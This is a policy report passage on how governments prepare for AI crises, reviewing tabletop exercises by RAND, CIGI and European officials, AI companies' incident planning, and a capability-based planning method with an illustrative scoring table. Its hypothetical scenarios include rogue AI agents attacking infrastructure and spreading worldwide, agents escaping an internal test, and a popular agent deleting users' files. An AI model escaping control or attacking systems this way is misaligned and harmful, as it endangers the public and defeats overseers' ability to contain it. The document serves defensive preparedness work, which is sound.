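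In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, co-hosted a broader full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI on how AI might develop. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but describes its findings as preliminary.

RAND has run a series of such exercises. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year. In one of them, players act as the US president's most senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

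*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this scenario. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the last run. The other participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue agent had. Doing both would have been very hard, so they looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they could still have a lot to regret if they isolated data centres that turned out not to be compromised.

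The players also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them, and wanted manual backups. In two of the runs, they discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played a different scenario, with 15 to 20 in each country acting as cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. Then a rival company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

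The officials had no agreed triggers, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is good evidence for settling a definition and a severity scale in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was, and acting against a state-funded company meant admitting their own failure. They found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning.

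Attribution was again a problem in seven games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. RAND's report on the games, part of its *Infinite Potential* series, adds that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

Some other exercises treat AI mainly as a weapon or a defence in a conflict between countries. In April 2026, 14 technology executives met at the Pentagon to discuss which existing AI tools could protect military networks in a future Indo-Pacific crisis, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Members of Congress and their staff have simulated AI-backed attacks on American ports, railways and airports during a crisis over Taiwan (SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate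 AI-backed cyberattack*). These exercises are useful, but they assume a foreign enemy from the start. An emergency plan also needs to be tested on the more awkward case in which the source is a domestic company that is trying to help.

All of these exercises were discussions. They tested what people would decide, but not whether anybody could carry out the decision.

### The companies' own planning

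In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI incident. They thought the most likely incident was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. Several insiders expected a major incident within six to 12 months, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios without assuming they are inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

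These forecasters know the technology well, but they are anonymous and give no reasoning that outsiders can check. Not all security professionals agree with them. In Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, Greg Notch, chief technology officer of Expel, calls Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

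Much of the companies' reported planning is about politics, because they expect a public backlash and want to brief Congress before it writes laws in anger. That is understandable for a company, but it doesn't help a hospital that has lost its software. Governments should ask developers to rehearse with them how to find every copy of a model, suspend it, and prove to an outsider that it has stopped.

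### Planning for what a government must be able to do

An exercise tests a plan against one scenario, and the real emergency will differ from it. From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading Covid-19 before they had symptoms, or without ever having any. Capability-based planning, which defence planners have used for decades, is meant to avoid this mistake. Planners work out what a government must be able to do across many scenarios, without first deciding which is most likely.

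Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried the method on four classes of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three features, or "axes", each with two possible values, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts by itself or needs a person's approval.

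Choosing scenarios in this way makes it harder for planners to fill the list with whatever worries them most. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government used for national planning in the 2000s were about terrorism. Four classes of eight scenarios should give 32, but the pilot's library has 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another, so the coverage isn't quite as even as the method is meant to make it.

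The paper lists 65 capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "compute". For each capability in each scenario, the raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- *Applicable:* does the scenario create a need for it?
- *Deployable:* could a competent government improvise it in time?
- *Necessary:* would the response fail without it?

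They also score each capability from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and on "externalities", the harm that the action itself does. If a capability isn't applicable, they leave the rest blank. A capability marked "no" for deployable is still an option, but the government has to prepare it beforehand.

A government can then apply whichever decision rule it prefers. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities. The example capability in the table is ordering cloud providers to cut off a model. The table uses the pilot's three axes for cyberattacks, but the scenarios and scores are invented.

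| Axes | Scenario | Applicable | Effectiveness | Externalities | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, concentrated, autonomous | A hostile state's secret model attacks the power grid from the state's own servers | Yes | 1 | 1 | No |
| Intended, concentrated, human-approved | A developer's employee uses an unreleased model on rented servers to rob banks | Yes | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Intended, widespread, autonomous | A criminal worm runs an open-weight model on thousands of private machines | Yes | 1 | 1 | No |
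| Intended, widespread, human-approved | Many gangs use one popular model to attack hospitals | Yes | 2 | 3 | No |
| Unintended, concentrated, autonomous | Agents escape from an internal test and break into companies | Yes | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Unintended, concentrated, human-approved | An engineer at a bank approves a faulty update that an AI wrote, and payments stop | No | – | – | No |
| Unintended, widespread, autonomous | A popular agent starts deleting its users' files | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
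| Unintended, widespread, human-approved | Phone networks fail because of code that programmers accepted from an AI assistant last year | No | – | – | No |

The cut-off order counts in three of the eight scenarios. It fails in the gang scenario because it would also take the model away from hospitals in countries that aren't under attack.

Suppose that coordinating agencies and companies under one lead scores 2 for effectiveness and 1 for externalities in all eight scenarios. It would count in every scenario, so a government following the no-regret rule would work on it first. A minister who wanted only decisive actions would require an effectiveness score of 3. Coordination would then not count in any scenario, though the cut-off order would still count in three.

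### What the pilot found

The pilot's results look similar. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most of the rules. But when only decisive actions counted, containing a deployed model came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. If most rules produce nearly the same order, a government can start on coordination before its ministers agree how much risk to accept.

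Twelve of the 13 capabilities the team rated would usually need to be prepared before an emergency. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible, since most countries already have health agencies and cyber response teams, but few have anyone whose job is to stop an escaped model.

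The most worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 54%. A government that fixed half of its gaps might be hardly any safer.

These figures are weak evidence, as Mengesha and colleagues admit. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. The score for any action that no government has taken is an informed guess. The figure of 12 is the highest for any scenario, not the average. The definition of "necessary" also includes capabilities that other necessary measures depend on, which raises the number. A yes-or-no gate can't show that a government with nine of the 12 capabilities might still prevent half the harm.

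The ranking also depends on which scenarios are listed. The pilot gives them all equal weight, so adding ten more cyberattacks would raise the ranking of every capability that is useful against cyberattacks. The method also doesn't cover when to act, so a government would still need triggers.

Completing the ratings would be feasible. There are 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations, and if three raters each spent ten minutes on every one, the work would take 910 hours in total, or about 24 weeks of one person's time. Ten minutes is probably optimistic, because raters have to divide each scenario into stages and find the earliest one at which a government would know enough to act. Even at an hour per rating, the work would take about three people a year.

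The four tests could then replace some of the guesses. For example, raters may believe a government could reach a developer's engineers within an hour, and a few calls at night would show whether they are right.

### The UK's assessment of 23 capabilities

The UK government already checks its capabilities from time to time, although not for AI in particular. The Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes the National Capabilities Assessment as an internal assessment of how prepared the government is for its reasonable worst-case scenarios. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and was the first to have a dedicated red team to look for faults in it as a critic or opponent would.

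The pilot estimates what AI crises would demand, assuming a generically competent government. The British assessment examines what one real government can do, but the UK's risk register has no worst-case AI scenario, so the assessors have nothing specific to AI to measure the 23 capabilities against. Mengesha and colleagues add that no department is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

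The government could fix much of this by giving the assessors four or five AI scenarios next time. It could also use the national home defence exercise planned for 2027, which will involve everyone from local responders to ministers. Including a group of AI agents whose developer nobody can identify in that exercise would cost little, and would show whether the people in charge of a conflict might mistake an accident for an attack.

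### What exercises cannot show

No exercise can show how likely an emergency is, or what an AI system would do in one, because people write the scenario. In RAND's Los Angeles scenario, the players learned who was responsible by waiting for the second turn. Real responders would have to work that out themselves and might get it wrong.

Exercises are also better at showing what participants want than what would help them. Players asked for rapid attribution in all four runs, but that doesn't prove it would have improved their decisions. Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with players who have that ability. If those players did no better, the government could spend its money on something else.

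Conditions are also easier in an exercise than in a real emergency. Participants have usually slept, the phones work, and mistakes don't kill anyone. Organisers may prefer tests they expect to pass, and the prospect of publicity could strengthen that preference.

That is one argument against publishing the results, and the other is that they might help an attacker. But secrecy makes it easy to leave problems unfixed. The Cabinet Office says it is addressing "systemic findings" from the 2026 assessment but doesn't say what they are, so outsiders can't judge its progress. It aims to publish a report on Exercise PEGASUS, the UK's largest pandemic exercise, in winter 2026. The United States already publishes some results. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a national exercise that mainly affected food and agriculture, found that organisations still had trouble linking their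 technical response to their business response.

Mengesha and colleagues favour publishing gaps in capability, partly because an adversary could infer them anyway. That argument holds for gaps in the law, which anyone can read, but less clearly for a duty desk that takes 50 minutes to answer on Sundays. A government should publish which tests it ran, whether it met its targets, and who must fix each failure and by when. It can withhold exploitable details until the repair is done, as long as a committee of legislators sees the full results. The committee should count a failure as fixed only when the same people, or their successors, have passed the same test, which for the duty desk means another call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.
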